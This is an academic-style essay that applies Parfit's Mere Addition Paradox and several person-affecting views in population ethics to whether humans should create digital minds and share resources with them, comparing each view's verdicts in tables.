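In the arm case, you may do nothing because helping would require such a great sacrifice. People who decide not to create digital minds don't need that excuse, so Parfit's other example is closer to their situation. A woman can have a child with a handicap that isn't severe, or have no child. Parfit thinks she may do either, and that neither choice is worse. If she could also have this same child without the handicap, it would be wrong to have him with it. She may still choose to have no child, because there would then be no child whom she had failed to benefit.

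The options match those for digital minds as follows.

| The woman's options | The humans' options | When all three are possible |
|---|---|---|
| No child | A: no minds | permissible |
| A child with the handicap | A+: minds at 20, and no sharing | wrong |
| The same child without it | B: the same minds at 40 | permissible for the woman; disputed for the humans |

If nobody could ever raise the minds above 20, the humans could choose either A or A+ without doing wrong. If sharing is possible, creating the minds and keeping everything is wrong, but creating nobody is still permissible. A+ is therefore a worse choice than A, as Boonin-Vail's solution requires.

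However, the example condemns only people who create minds and refuse to share. A woman who has the child and prevents the handicap has done nothing wrong, and if the analogy held throughout, people who created minds and then shared with them would also have done nothing wrong. The nine humans want to say that B is also a worse choice than A, which requires a further argument.

The analogy is weakest where the improvement requires a sacrifice from others. Parfit does not mention anyone else giving something up to prevent the child's handicap, whereas each human gives up 60 to raise the minds from 20 to 40. Suppose the woman could pay for the treatment only with money that her older children badly need. Her duty to provide it is then less obvious, and someone could reasonably think that she owes it to the older children not to put herself in this position.

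The arm case depends on sacrifice in the same way. Saving only one arm is perverse because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. If saving the second arm required as much sacrifice as saving the first, you could save only one without doing wrong. Improving on A+ does require a sacrifice from the humans, so stopping there can't be wrong for the reason that saving only one arm is. It is wrong only if the minds have a just claim to the improvement, and the two-step argument assumes they do.

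The child example does weaken one possible defence of that argument. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) discusses Gregory Kavka's principle that if you may choose X when the alternative is Y, and Y when the alternative is Z, then you may choose X when all three are available. The humans may choose B over A+, and A+ over A, so the principle would permit them to choose B even when they could have stayed in A. But it would also permit the woman to have the child with the handicap when she could have prevented the handicap, because she may choose having him with it over having no child, and having no child over having him without it. Arrhenius therefore doubts the principle, and anyone who claims that two acceptable steps must make the overall change acceptable needs a different argument.

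### If B is better, why is it wrong to choose it?

Parfit's main reply to Boonin-Vail is that a consistent belief still needs a reason. We can consistently believe that Queen Victoria had an even number of hairs on her head when she was crowned, but nobody is entitled to believe it without a reason. Similarly, someone who thinks choosing B is worse than choosing A has to say why.

Parfit's paradox is an argument against the easiest answer, that B is a worse outcome. Boonin-Vail's fallback is that the paradox shows at most that B is not worse than A, not that B is better. He concludes that A is at least as good as B and might be better, so we should choose A. Parfit replies that related arguments, such as his Second Paradox, do imply that an outcome like B is better. That would apply to digital minds if their work first raised each human from 100 to 105, because A+ would then be better than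 A, and B better still. Boonin-Vail also appeals to the idea that what matters is making people happier, not making more happy people. Parfit thinks this fails because it can't explain what is wrong with choices that determine who will exist.

The remaining claim is that choosing B would be worse *even if* B were the better outcome. Parfit agrees that it might be wrong to produce a better outcome if doing so violated a deontological constraint, a rule against treating people in certain ways even for the sake of good results. But he finds no constraint against having more than two children, and if everyone could make the outcome better by having four, he can't see why they shouldn't.

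Arrhenius calls Parfit's demand question-begging. We could say that people ought to choose A over B because of what the lives are like, without first deciding which outcome is better. Such a reason need not be decisive when other options are available. In the running example, the reason could be that everyone has 100 in A and only 40 in B. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks every reason for choosing must come from a ranking of outcomes. It is less likely to persuade someone who thinks B is better, since that person already knew how well the lives went.

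The nine humans can object that each of them is alive now, will lose 60 and has not agreed to it. Many people believe that we may not impose large losses on some people just because others will gain more. For example, surgeons may not take a healthy person's kidney without consent, even if the recipient would gain more than the donor would lose. The minds also have a weaker case than a patient who will die without a kidney, because nobody goes without anything if the minds are never made. So a foreseeable loss to existing humans seems to be the kind of reason Parfit asked for.

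How much this shows depends on who makes the choice because, as with the baby on the doorstep, only people who took no part in the decision can complain. If all 10 humans decide together, they are like the rescuer who may refuse to give up so much for a stranger. They may stay in A, but choosing B would be generous, and it would be odd to call that the worse choice. It is therefore much more plausible that choosing B is worse than choosing A when people impose the loss on others than when they accept it themselves.

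The size of the loss matters too. Nearly every birth imposes some loss on somebody, so a constraint against imposing any loss would forbid far too much. A constraint against imposing a loss of 60 out of 100 is more plausible, though it is hard to say how large a loss must be before the constraint applies.

This reason for preferring A to B also has little to do with option-dependence. If making the minds required 60 from each human at the start, A+ would be impossible to reach, but the humans' complaint would be at least as strong. Option-dependence explains why they can't avoid the problem by creating the minds and keeping their 100, as they could if sharing were impossible.

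### Choices that all seem wrong

Boonin-Vail's solution does not remove every paradox about choices. Arrhenius constructs another paradox that already allows for option-dependence. The figures below adapt it to digital minds, which this time are useful enough to raise the humans to 105 before anyone shares resources.

| Outcome | 10 humans | 990 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | none |
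| A+ | 105 each | 1 each |
| C | 3 each | 3 each |
| D | 4 each | 4 each |

Suppose all four are possible. Choosing C is wrong, because D has the same number of individuals and everyone in D is better off than anyone in C. If C is wrong, A+ must be wrong too, because C is perfectly equal and has a higher average, 3 instead of about 2. If A+ is wrong, so is A, because in A+ the humans are better off and the minds have lives worth living. If A is wrong despite its excellent lives, D must also be wrong, because lives in D are barely worth living. Every option is then wrong. Arrhenius finds this unacceptable, because it should always be possible to avoid acting wrongly.

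The existing humans can deny that A must be wrong if A+ is. A+ is wrong because the minds receive less than justice requires, but nobody in A has been denied anything. Similarly, in Parfit's example, the fact that it would be wrong for the woman to have the child with the handicap doesn't make it wrong for her to have no child.

Arrhenius grants that this step is the weakest and may take too little account of the other options. But he reports that he still reaches the contradiction when he replaces this step with principles that are much harder to reject. One of them is, roughly, that it would be wrong to add some number of horrible lives when one could add good lives instead. The contradiction is a serious problem for any theory of population, including those of people who want to create the minds, so it gives us no special reason to dismiss the humans' complaint.

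### Can outcomes depend on options too?

Parfit applies option-dependence only to choices. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) extends it to the goodness of outcomes, and Frick returns to this idea in the chapter *Context-Dependent Betterness and the Mere Addition Paradox*. On his account, one outcome is better than another in a given choice just when, and because, a fully informed person would have more reason, all things considered, to bring it about. If our reasons depend on the available options, then which outcome is better also depends on them.

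Frick thinks that each of Parfit's three beliefs is true when only the two outcomes it mentions are possible. When all three are possible, he first asks which outcome we should choose if the extra people are going to exist, and answers B. He then compares B with A. In the running example, the humans fall from 100 to 40, which is clearly worse. The 90 minds can't make up for this, because Frick holds that we have no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good. So A is better than B, and B is better than A+, which makes A+ worse than A. Frick finds this plausible in its own right, because the worse-off group in A+ can complain of injustice once B is possible, whereas nobody in A can.

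This ranking is nearly ideal for existing humans because it puts a world without digital minds first. But it also puts sharing above refusing to share, so it doesn't justify humans keeping everything once the minds exist.

*Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (Temkin 1987) draws a more radical lesson, that "better than" may not be transitive. Some of Parfit's remarks suggest that how bad the inequality in A+ is depends only on what A+ is compared with. It is bad compared with B, where the same people are more equal, but not compared with A, where the worse-off people don't exist. (Frick notes that this is not Temkin's own view of equality.) A+ would then be no worse than A, even when B is possible. Yet A is better than B and B is better than A+, so transitivity would require A to be better than A+. Temkin doesn't insist on giving up transitivity. He argues that we must give up either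 it or some other belief that seems obvious, according to *Rethinking the Good*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Frick replies that the inequality in A+ seemed harmless only because nobody could remove it without preventing the worse-off people from existing. When B is possible, people can remove the inequality and everyone can still exist. How bad the inequality is should therefore depend on all the available options, not just the one we compare with A+.

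Frick seems right about this, and his view is also easier to act on. In the running example, A is the only outcome that isn't worse than another, even on Temkin's ranking. But suppose the minds first raise the humans to 105. On Temkin's ranking, A+ is then better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B, so whatever the humans choose, they could have chosen something better. Frick's method still puts A first.

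### Could a cable that nobody lays make the world worse?

The main objection to Frick's view is Parfit's earlier point that the goodness of an outcome can't depend on whether something that never happened was possible. Suppose there are two worlds, each with 10 humans at 100 and 90 digital minds at 20. In the first, the humans could lay a cable to supply the minds with more electricity but never do, while in the second no such cable is possible. Every life goes equally well in both worlds, yet on Frick's view only the first is worse than A.

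Frick answers that some of what makes an outcome bad, such as injustice, depends on what people could have done. This is plausible about injustice. If one patient dies because no drug exists and another because a pharmacist has locked the drug away, only the second death is unjust, though the two may be equally bad for the patients. It is less clear that the injustice makes the *outcome* worse. The two outcomes may be equally bad, even though the pharmacist acted worse than anyone in the first case.

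He also uses an example from Frances Kamm, in which adding an option that you don't take can change which of the other two you should choose. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw Peter off a bridge into its path, which would paralyse him. Many people think that you must let the five die. Now suppose that you could also redirect the trolley towards Peter, killing him and saving the five, and that this would be permissible. If you would otherwise redirect the trolley, it may become permissible to throw him off the bridge, since being paralysed is better for him than being killed.

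But Parfit already agrees that choices can work like this. The example supports a conclusion about outcomes only if we accept Frick's account of "better", and Parfit thought that our beliefs about outcomes often come first and help to determine what we ought to do. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Frick counts the act that produces a state of affairs as part of the outcome, so refusing to lay a cable is part of one outcome and not the other. The existing humans don't need to settle any of this, because they are deciding what to do, and for that it is enough that what they ought to choose can depend on which other options they have.

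A more damaging objection concerns Frick's claim that A is better than B. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for counting people's suffering as a reason to oppose a world in which they would exist without considering whether their flourishing could be a reason to favour one. If it could, the good lives of 90 minds at 40 would count in favour of B and might outweigh the humans' loss. In that case, B would come first in Frick's ranking. Creating the minds and refusing to share would still be wrong, but the humans could no longer claim that creating nobody would have been better.

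## Which person-affecting views would forbid the creation?

Not every person-affecting view supports existing humans who don't want to fall from 100 to 40, even though B is worse for every human. The views differ on whose losses count and whether a good new life can make up for them. Several permit humans to create the minds and then share with them, while the view that gives the minds the least weight permits creating them and sharing nothing.

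### Counting only the people who already exist

The simplest narrow view considers only the people alive when the choice is made. Each human has 100 in both A and A+, so those outcomes tie, and B is worse than either. The humans may create the minds or not, but they may not create them and then share.

This view therefore doesn't forbid creation. It rejects premise 2 of the two-step argument, that B is better than A+, because the minds' gain of 1,800 belongs to beings who don't exist at the time of the choice. If the minds' work first raises each human from 100 to 105, the view requires the humans to create the minds and leave them at 20.

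If digital minds will be conscious and have full claims, it is hard to accept that people may create them without considering how they will live, even if nobody owes it to a possible mind to create it.

### Dasgupta's two stages

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a method that takes the minds' interests into account without giving them a claim to exist. As *Repugnance and replacement* describes it, we first rule out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. We then choose the remaining outcome that is best for the people who will exist whatever we do.

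In the running example, A+ and B both contain 100 individuals, and B is better, so the first stage removes A+. The second stage compares A with B from the humans' point of view and selects A, so the humans may not create the minds.

Dasgupta's *Lives and well-being* (1988) gives a reason for treating the two comparisons differently. He argues that non-existence is not a state, so choices that affect how many people there will be are different in kind from choices about a fixed population. We shouldn't expect one ethical ordering to cover both. Every individual in A+ also exists in B, so we can ask how each of them fares in the two outcomes. We can't ask this about the minds when we compare A with B, because they don't exist in A.

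Anyone who uses the method has to reject premise 3, which states that the two comparisons together imply that B is not worse than A. In pairwise comparisons, A+ ties with A, B beats A+, and A beats B. Broome says in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996) that "at least as good as" is transitive as a matter of logic. If he is right, these verdicts can't all be about which outcome is better, though they can still be about what to choose.

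The method is fragile as it stands. *Repugnance and replacement* points out that adding one person to the equal outcome disables the first stage. Suppose B contained 91 minds instead of 90. A+ and B would no longer have the same number of individuals, so A+ would survive to the second stage, where it ties with A. It would be absurd if the humans were allowed to create the minds and keep everything just because the fairer alternative contained one more mind.

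The post suggests ruling out an outcome when several theories of value agree that another is better. With 91 minds, B has a total of 4,040 and an average of 40, compared with 2,800 and 28 in A+, so A+ is again ruled out. A is not ruled out, because no other outcome has a higher average. This seems a sensible fix, though the result depends on which theories are included.

Dasgupta's method can also leave existing humans much worse off than they could have been. Suppose each human would have only 41 in A but 200 in A+, and nothing else changes. B still has a higher total than A+ and is more equal, so the first stage removes A+ and the second selects A, leaving each human with 41 instead of 200. The humans might wonder how this serves existing people. The best answer is that they could have had 200 only by creating minds and denying them a fair share.

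### Adding up complaints

Another approach gives every individual a complaint if they could have been better off, and tells us to keep the total as small as possible. Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, calls his version the Harm Minimizing View. It works as follows:

1. For each individual, find the highest level of welfare they would have in any available outcome, counting non-existence as zero.
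2. For each outcome, measure how far each individual who exists in it falls below that level.
3. Add up these shortfalls and choose an outcome with the smallest total.

Individuals who don't exist in an outcome add nothing to its total. So nobody has a complaint about not being created, but someone with a life not worth living has a complaint about being created. Meacham describes the view as a quantitative version of one that Melinda Roberts published in 1998. He thinks the two have almost identical implications for what to do, although hers doesn't cover some cases that his does.

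In the running example, the best available level is 100 for a human and 40 for a mind. Nobody in A falls short of their best level, so the total shortfall is 0. In A+, each of the 90 minds is 20 below its best level, for a total of 1,800. In B, each of the 10 humans is 60 below, for a total of 600. A has the smallest total, so the view forbids creating the minds.

The totals change if one of the outcomes isn't available. If B is impossible, a mind can do no better than 20, so A and A+ both total 0 and the humans may choose either. If A is impossible because the minds already exist, the humans must choose B, since 600 is less than 1,800. If A+ is impossible, they must choose A. So the view matches all three of Parfit's beliefs about pairs of outcomes, and still gives a definite answer when all three outcomes are possible.

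It can do this because it is option-dependent. Once B is possible, A+ is the worst of the three choices, so premise 1 fails. Meacham argues that option-dependence is a strength here, because no theory without it can match our judgements about all three pairs and always leave us something permissible to do. (He also has a way of pairing up different people across outcomes, which he uses for choices that affect who will exist. It makes no difference in this example.)

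Of the views so far, this one comes closest to the humans' complaint. It forbids creating the minds because of what humans would lose by sharing, and it would permit creating them if sharing were impossible. But it doesn't always favor existing humans, because it requires them to share if the minds already exist.

The view can even require creating the minds. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that they raise total output from 1,000 to 20,000. Humans have 1,820 each if they keep everything beyond the minds' upkeep of 20 each, and everyone has 200 if they share equally. If we treat these figures as welfare, the total shortfall is 17,200 without the minds and 16,200 with them, whether or not the humans share. Because the shortfall is largest without the minds, the view forbids not creating them and permits either of the other two options.

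The tie between keeping and sharing is a weakness. It arises because in this example each unit a human gives up adds exactly one unit to the minds, and the view counts only the size of the shortfalls, not who is worse off to begin with. A human at 1,820 has as strong a complaint as a mind at 20 if both fall short by the same amount. Meacham acknowledges that theories like his tend to leave out rights, justice and equality, and suggests that some of these might be built into the measure of well-being. Without such a change, the view gives no grounds for rejecting A+ as unjust. It rejects A+ in the running example only because the minds there have less than the 40 they could have had.

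### How small a loss is enough?

Suppose that sharing required much less of the humans, who could raise all the minds from 20 to 99 by giving up one point each. Everyone would then have 99. A still has a total of 0, while A+ now totals 7,110 and B totals 10. The view still selects A, so it would forbid creating 90 minds with excellent lives in order to spare ten very well-off people a loss they might hardly notice.

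Meacham's own example is similar. He compares ten people at 10 with twenty people at 9, and his view requires the smaller population. He finds this acceptable because he thinks our intuitions favour either the smaller population or a free choice between the two. But a free choice seems much more plausible than a prohibition when the loss is so small. The humans may be entitled to refuse to give up one point each, but that doesn't make it wrong for them to agree.

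One repair is to ignore complaints from people who consent, as a view by the philosopher Joe Horton does. If all ten humans agree to give up a point, nobody in B has a complaint that counts, and the humans may choose either A or B. This fits the earlier conclusion that people who choose to create the minds can't complain about what they give up. But if nine agree and one refuses, B still has a total of 1, which is more than 0, so one human could veto the creation of 90 minds to avoid losing a single point.

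The view also forbids some creation that leaves existing humans no worse off. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* gives the example of someone expecting twins. Parents have to divide their time and money, and however they do it, each twin could have had a little more. If they have no children, nobody falls short. So if shortfalls count against creating people and good lives don't count in favour, having twins seems wrong.

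Something similar would happen whenever people could divide hardware between digital minds in more than one way. Suppose a spare server could run two minds at 60 each, or one at 70 and the other at 50. If both get 60, one of them gets 10 less than the 70 it could have had. If they get 70 and 50, the other gets 10 less than the 60 it could have had. Creating neither mind leaves no shortfall, so the view forbids creating the pair. Humans who cite this view against the two-step argument would be relying on a principle that forbids creating most groups of minds, whether or not humans would have to share anything with them.

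### Lives that could have been better

The trouble with twins is part of a wider problem that Jacob Ross identified. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, discusses several versions of the idea that an outcome can be better only if someone fares better in it. He objects that such views can give us a reason to prefer that someone never exists over their having a good life that could have been better. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, gives a version of Ross's case with these numbers:

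| Option | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 |

The third option is clearly wrong, because it makes Anne's life terrible. The second seems by far the best, since Anne is better off than in the first and Bob has a good life. But the shortfalls in the three options are 9, 990 and 2,010, so minimising complaints requires the first. Bob's complaint that he could have had 1,000 rules out the second option, so he never exists. Horton calls this a backfiring objection, because Bob would be glad that nobody acted on it.

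In the running example, this problem affects the verdict on A+, where the minds at 20 complain that they could have had 40. They too would presumably rather live at 20 than never live. But by assumption they also don't get what justice requires in A+, which is another reason to rule it out. The problem doesn't affect the verdict on B, where only the humans have complaints.

Ross's objection is much stronger if the minds are super-beneficiaries. Suppose the humans have these options:

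- They create nobody and have 100 each.
- They create 90 minds, and everyone has 105.
- They create the same minds and give them everything, so that each mind has 1,000 and each human has 0.

The shortfalls are 50, 80,550 and 1,050, so the view requires the humans to create nobody. Yet the second option is best for the humans and gives every mind an excellent life. The view forbids it only because the minds could have had even more if the humans had sacrificed themselves. With super-beneficiaries, such a sacrifice may nearly always be an option.

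### Replies to Ross

Michael McDermott (2019) replies by limiting which complaints count. As Campbell explains it, a person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative is both better for them and involves less total harm. Bob can't object to having 10, because the only option that is better for him involves more harm. The view therefore permits the second option in Ross's case, but it also permits the first, which leaves Anne at 1 for no good reason.

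McDermott's view would still give existing humans in the running example the verdict they want. The minds can object to A+ because B is better for them and has a lower total, 600 instead of 1,800. The humans can object to B because A is better for them and has a total of 0. Nobody can object to A. But McDermott's view doesn't help with the super-beneficiaries. The minds in that case can object to having 105 because giving them everything has a much lower total, so the humans must still create nobody.

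Horton's view (2021) is more demanding. On Campbell's statement of it, someone who hasn't consented can reasonably object to an outcome only if there is an alternative that

- is better for them,
- gives more total welfare to the people in the outcome they object to,
- has a higher total overall, and
- is not itself open to a reasonable objection.

The humans can no longer reasonably object to B. A is better for them, but the 100 individuals who exist in B get a total of only 1,000 in A, counting the minds' non-existence as zero, compared with 4,000 in B. The minds can still object to A+, because B gives the same individuals a larger total and nobody can reasonably object to B. So Horton's view permits A and B and forbids only A+, where the minds are created but the humans don't share with them.

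The verdict on B may depend on when the humans object. Thornley (2023), in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, quotes Horton's wording, which refers to the people who "currently exist". Once the minds exist, this wording doesn't change the result. Before they exist, the only people to consider are the ten humans, who would have 1,000 between them in A and 400 in B. If the humans can object at that point, their objection seems reasonable after all.

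Abelard Podgorski compares the options two at a time, as in a tournament. In his view, if someone exists in only one of two outcomes, their good life there can offset other people's complaints about that outcome. One option defeats another if it leaves less complaint after this offsetting. The humans have a complaint of 600 about B compared with A, but the minds' lives can offset up to 3,600, so no complaint remains and neither option defeats the other. A and A+ also tie. B defeats A+ because the minds exist in both, so their lives offset nothing, and their complaint of 1,800 about A+ is larger than the humans' 600 about B.

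Podgorski then rules out an option only if some other option defeats both it and everything it defeats. B defeats A+, and A+ defeats nothing, so A+ is ruled out. A and B remain permissible, as on Horton's view.

Teruji Thomas reaches the same result differently. According to *Repugnance and replacement*, one outcome beats another on his view only if it involves less harm and has a higher total. B beats A+ on both counts. A involves less harm than B but has a lower total, so neither beats the other, and the humans may choose either.

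McDermott's view is the only one of these four that still forbids creation in the running example. It is also the only one that gives no credit for the minds' good lives, and the two facts are probably connected. The natural way to stop complaints from backfiring is to let a good life offset them, but once 90 good lives count in this way, they can also outweigh the humans' loss of 600.

### Thornley's objections to the replies

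Thornley argues that Horton's view still has the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose we can create Amy alone at welfare level 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Horton's view permits the first and the third but forbids the second, because Bobby can object that he could have had 100. It is very strange that we may create Amy with a life barely worth living but may not create both of them with much better lives.

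The super-beneficiaries raise the same problem. On Horton's view, the minds can object to an outcome where everyone has 105, because giving the minds everything would raise the total from 10,500 to 90,000. The humans can't reasonably object to being left with nothing, since every alternative has a far lower total. So the humans may create no minds, or may create them and give everything away, but may not choose the outcome where everyone has 105, even though it is good for everyone.

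Podgorski's view does better in that case, and permits everyone to have 105. Thornley objects that the view lets an irrelevant bad option make a terrible choice permissible. If we can either give Amy 100, or give Amy 0 and create Bobby at 2, the view requires us to give Amy 100. But if we could also create Bobby alone at 1, the terrible choice of giving Amy 0 and Bobby 2 would defeat this new option, because Bobby is better off, while giving Amy 100 would not. No option would then defeat both the terrible choice and everything that choice defeats, so the terrible choice would become permissible.

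The running example has the same structure if the minds first raise the humans from 100 to 105. A+ then defeats A, because each human would be 5 worse off in A. B still defeats A+, but can no longer rule it out, because B doesn't defeat A. By Podgorski's rule, the gain of 5 for each human makes it permissible to exploit the minds by creating them and sharing nothing, which was forbidden before. The humans also may no longer refuse to create the minds.

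Under Thomas's view, the same small gain has a different effect. A+ now beats A, because it involves less harm and has a higher total, and B still beats A+. Only B is left, so the humans *must* create the minds and share with them, which leaves the humans at 40. That ought to worry anyone who hopes to persuade humans to accept digital minds by promising them a small benefit first.

### Counting the minds' lives as benefits

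On a wide view, the minds' benefits of 3,600 outweigh the humans' loss of 600, so the humans should create the minds and share. Someone who holds this kind of wide view accepts the two-step argument and goes beyond its conclusion, which is only that moving to B is acceptable.

Parfit thought of this view as person-affecting because it explains every judgement by what is good or bad for particular individuals. Thornley wouldn't call it that, because he reserves the term for views on which we never have to create people with good lives when all else is equal. A view that simply adds up these benefits favours A+ over A even when nobody else gains anything.

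Someone who accepts a wide view may still think that taking something from an existing person matters more than benefiting a new one. Suppose we multiply the losses of existing humans by a weight *w*. Compared with A, the value of B is then

3,600 − 600*w*

which is negative only if *w* is greater than 6. A human's loss of one point would have to count for more than six points of benefit to the minds before A was better than B.

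Even then, the weight wouldn't by itself give a reason against creating the minds. A+ leaves the humans no worse off than A and benefits the minds by 1,800, so it is better than A whatever the weight. A higher weight first counts against sharing. Going from A+ to B gives the minds another 1,800 but involves a weighted loss of 600*w* for the humans, so once *w* is greater than 3, the best option is to create the minds and share nothing. Forbidding creation requires a weight above 6 and a separate reason to rule out A+, such as that it is unjust.

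The threshold of 6 also depends on the number of minds in the example, and would be 60 if there were 900 instead of 90 and everyone stayed at the same levels. If people can copy digital minds easily, no fixed weight will protect existing humans for long. But a weight handles small losses more sensibly than minimising complaints does. If sharing leaves everyone at 99 and each human loses only one point, the minds gain 8,910 points in total and the humans lose 10, so the weight would have to exceed 891 to make B worse than A. A weight of 10 would therefore make B worse if each human lost 60 points, but not if each lost one.

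### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each view permits when all three outcomes are possible. In the third column, the minds' work first raises each human to 105 in A+, and B is unchanged.

| View | Running example | Humans first rise to 105 | Where the two-step argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only existing humans count | A or A+ | A+ | Premise 2 |
| Dasgupta's method | A | A | Premise 3 |
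| Meacham | A | A | Premise 1, once B is possible |
| McDermott | A | A | Premise 1, once B is possible |
| Horton | A or B | A or B | It succeeds |
| Podgorski | A or B | A+ or B | It succeeds |
| Thomas | A or B | B | It succeeds |
| Wide view | B | B | It succeeds |
| Wide view, weight above 6 | A+, or A if A+ is ruled out as unjust | The same | Premise 2 |

The last column concerns the running example, and Horton's row is based on the assumption that the minds count when the humans object. Only three of the nine views forbid creation without a separate principle of justice. Those three also forbid it when each human would lose only one point by sharing, so they are poor support for a complaint that is supposed to depend on how much the humans lose.

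### A proof that every version has a cost

Campbell argues that no improved theory of complaints will avoid all these difficulties. He considers any theory on which an option is permissible if it harms nobody. He counts an option as harming someone if they would be better off under another option, or if it gives them a life not worth living when they would never exist under another option. He sets aside matters such as special obligations. He doesn't discuss digital minds, but we can adapt his case by supposing that Ella is an existing human and that the other people in it are digital minds who will exist only if she or someone else creates them.

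| Option | Ella | A very large number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | never exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

Each option is hard to defend. The first leaves Ella with a life not worth living when she and everyone else could have had good lives. The second leaves each of an enormous number of minds 999 worse off. The third makes Ella's life even worse than the first does. If the first and third were the only options, the first would harm nobody, so it would be permissible on any of these theories. It would be bizarre if adding an option that is better for Ella required us to choose the one that is worst for her.

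Campbell proves that such a theory must either accept one of these implausible verdicts or say that every option is wrong. Minimising complaints leads to the first verdict. Ella falls short by 10 in the first option and 11 in the third, but even one mind's shortfall in the second is 999. So a view that seemed to protect existing humans from digital minds would leave Ella in misery, because the minds who could have shared a better world with her might have had even better lives.

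One solution, which Michael Otsuka suggests, is that the complaints of people who will exist anyway always override conflicting complaints from people whose existence depends on our choice. This gives the attractive answer that we should choose the second option for Ella's sake, however many minds could have had 1,000.

Campbell tests the idea on a version of the Mere Addition Paradox. Josie can live alone at 100, live at 101 while other people live at 1, or live at 99 along with everyone else. Absolute priority for Josie requires the second option, because only that option leaves her with no complaint. Campbell finds this wrong even if there is only one other person. For the same reason, if the minds' work would first raise humans to 105, absolute priority would require the humans to create the minds and leave the minds at 20.

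## Does it matter that creation and redistribution are separate decisions?

Comparing A, A+ and B side by side makes it look as if the humans pick one of the three and are done. In practice they would decide twice, perhaps years apart:

- Create no minds. This leads to A, with each human at 100.
- Create 90 minds, and then decide again:
  - Keep everything. This leads to A+, with each human at 100 and each mind at 20.
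  - Share. This leads to B, with everyone at 40.

The digital minds don't yet exist when humans decide whether to create them, but they do when humans decide whether to share resources with them. On a common narrow view, creating someone with a good life is neither good nor bad, but once that person exists, their welfare counts as much as anyone's. People who hold this view can therefore judge the same transfer differently before and after the minds are created.

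Suppose Nina, Saul and Ruth all hold it, and each in turn decides for all 10 humans. A company has offered each human a cent for permission to create the minds.

Nina considers one decision at a time. Creating the minds costs the humans nothing and earns them a cent each, so she agrees to it. There are now 90 minds whose interests count, and sharing would give them 1,800 and take 600 from the humans, so she shares. She ends up at B, the outcome she least wanted at the start.

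Saul foresees that once the minds exist, he will think it right to share, so for him creating them leads to B, not A+. Every human is 60 worse off in B than in A, so he turns down the cent.

Ruth plans to create the minds, keep the cent and stop at A+. But once the minds exist, she has to refuse claims that she accepts as valid, because she agrees that the minds count and that justice entitles them to more. Her only justification for refusing is that she planned to.

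Sticking to a plan can be a virtue, as in the case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she can tell that he will really pay her when they arrive. If he would decide afresh in town, when paying no longer does him any good, she leaves him behind. But while the hitchhiker sticks to his plan by giving the driver what he promised her, Ruth sticks to hers by depriving the minds of what she owes them, and they never agreed to the plan.

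### The money pump

In the forum post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (2022), Rohin Shah shows how someone who reasons like Nina can lose money for nothing. In World 1, Alice will never exist. In World 2 she will be slightly happy, and in World 3 very happy. Someone with Nina's view will accept a cent to move from World 1 to World 2, because they consider adding Alice neutral. They will pay a dollar to move to World 3, because that makes her much happier. Then they will accept a cent to return to World 1, because they consider it neutral whether she exists, and they end up where they began but 98 cents poorer.

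Nina makes only the first two trades, because once the minds exist, nobody can undo the fact that they have lived. The humans could delete them, but that would take good lives away from beings who now count. So Nina doesn't end up back where she started. She ends up in a world with 90 good lives that A lacks, and people disagree about whether those lives are worth a loss of 600 to the humans. In the money pump, by contrast, someone pays 98 cents to stay in World 1, which nobody thinks is worth it. Nina's path therefore counts less against her view than the money pump does, although the humans lose far more.

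The same reversal can happen on views that give new lives some weight. Shah considers a moderate view on which creating a happy person counts for a tenth as much as making an existing person happy. In the running example, before the minds exist, the 90 lives in B count for 360, less than the humans' loss of 600, so A is better than B. Once the minds exist, their gain of 1,800 from sharing counts in full, so B is better than A+.

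Saul's foresight is the obvious remedy. Shah replies that his argument is aimed at local decision rules, which ignore what the chooser will do later. A global rule, which selects a whole policy at once, can avoid the pump, though he thinks such rules have other problems. A local rule could also take its own future choices into account, as Saul does, but Shah doesn't expect great results from this. It seems to work well enough with only two decisions, since Saul has just one later choice to predict.

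One commenter on the post recommends Saul's approach, arguing that people who expect to give up a lot to improve Alice's life once she is born should decline the first trade. Another thinks it unreasonable for an ethical system's conclusions to change merely because time has passed, so that someone has to call the hospital to find out whether Alice has been born before deciding what her happiness is worth. This commenter also thinks an ethical system shouldn't make people block their own future choices.

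The complaint about time is a good objection to presentism, which counts only people alive now. Suppose the humans have placed an irrevocable order for the minds, which will start running on Tuesday. On Monday, a presentist could lock away all the spare electricity, leaving nothing to share the next day. But Saul needn't be a presentist. He can be a necessitarian, who counts everyone who will exist whatever he now chooses. The minds then count from the moment nobody can cancel the order. The decision to create them changes his judgement, and it isn't strange that a decision to create someone should also create duties.

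The complaint about frustrating one's own choices is weaker. A reply in the same discussion describes someone who would rather be a mediocre parent than have no child, but would rather have no child than do the work of being a good parent. If she had a child, she would think it better to be a good parent, so she doesn't have one. She has prevented herself from making a choice she would later have thought right, but she hasn't denied anyone anything.

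Avoiding duties does look bad when somebody already has a claim, as when a man crosses the road so that he won't have to notice an injured cyclist. But if Saul never creates the minds, there is nobody with a claim for him to avoid.

### Once the minds exist

Shulman and Bostrom ask separately how we should view the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries and how we should respond if they already existed. If they already existed, they say, the complications from person-affecting principles "drop away". The minds would then be among the people our choices can make better or worse off.

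Saul's objection therefore protects humans only if they act on it before the minds are created. Suppose the company creates the minds without asking him. He may be right that it should never have done so, but this gives him no reason to keep the minds at 20. By his own view, he and others who opposed creating the minds for the same reason would now have to support the transfers they had hoped to prevent.

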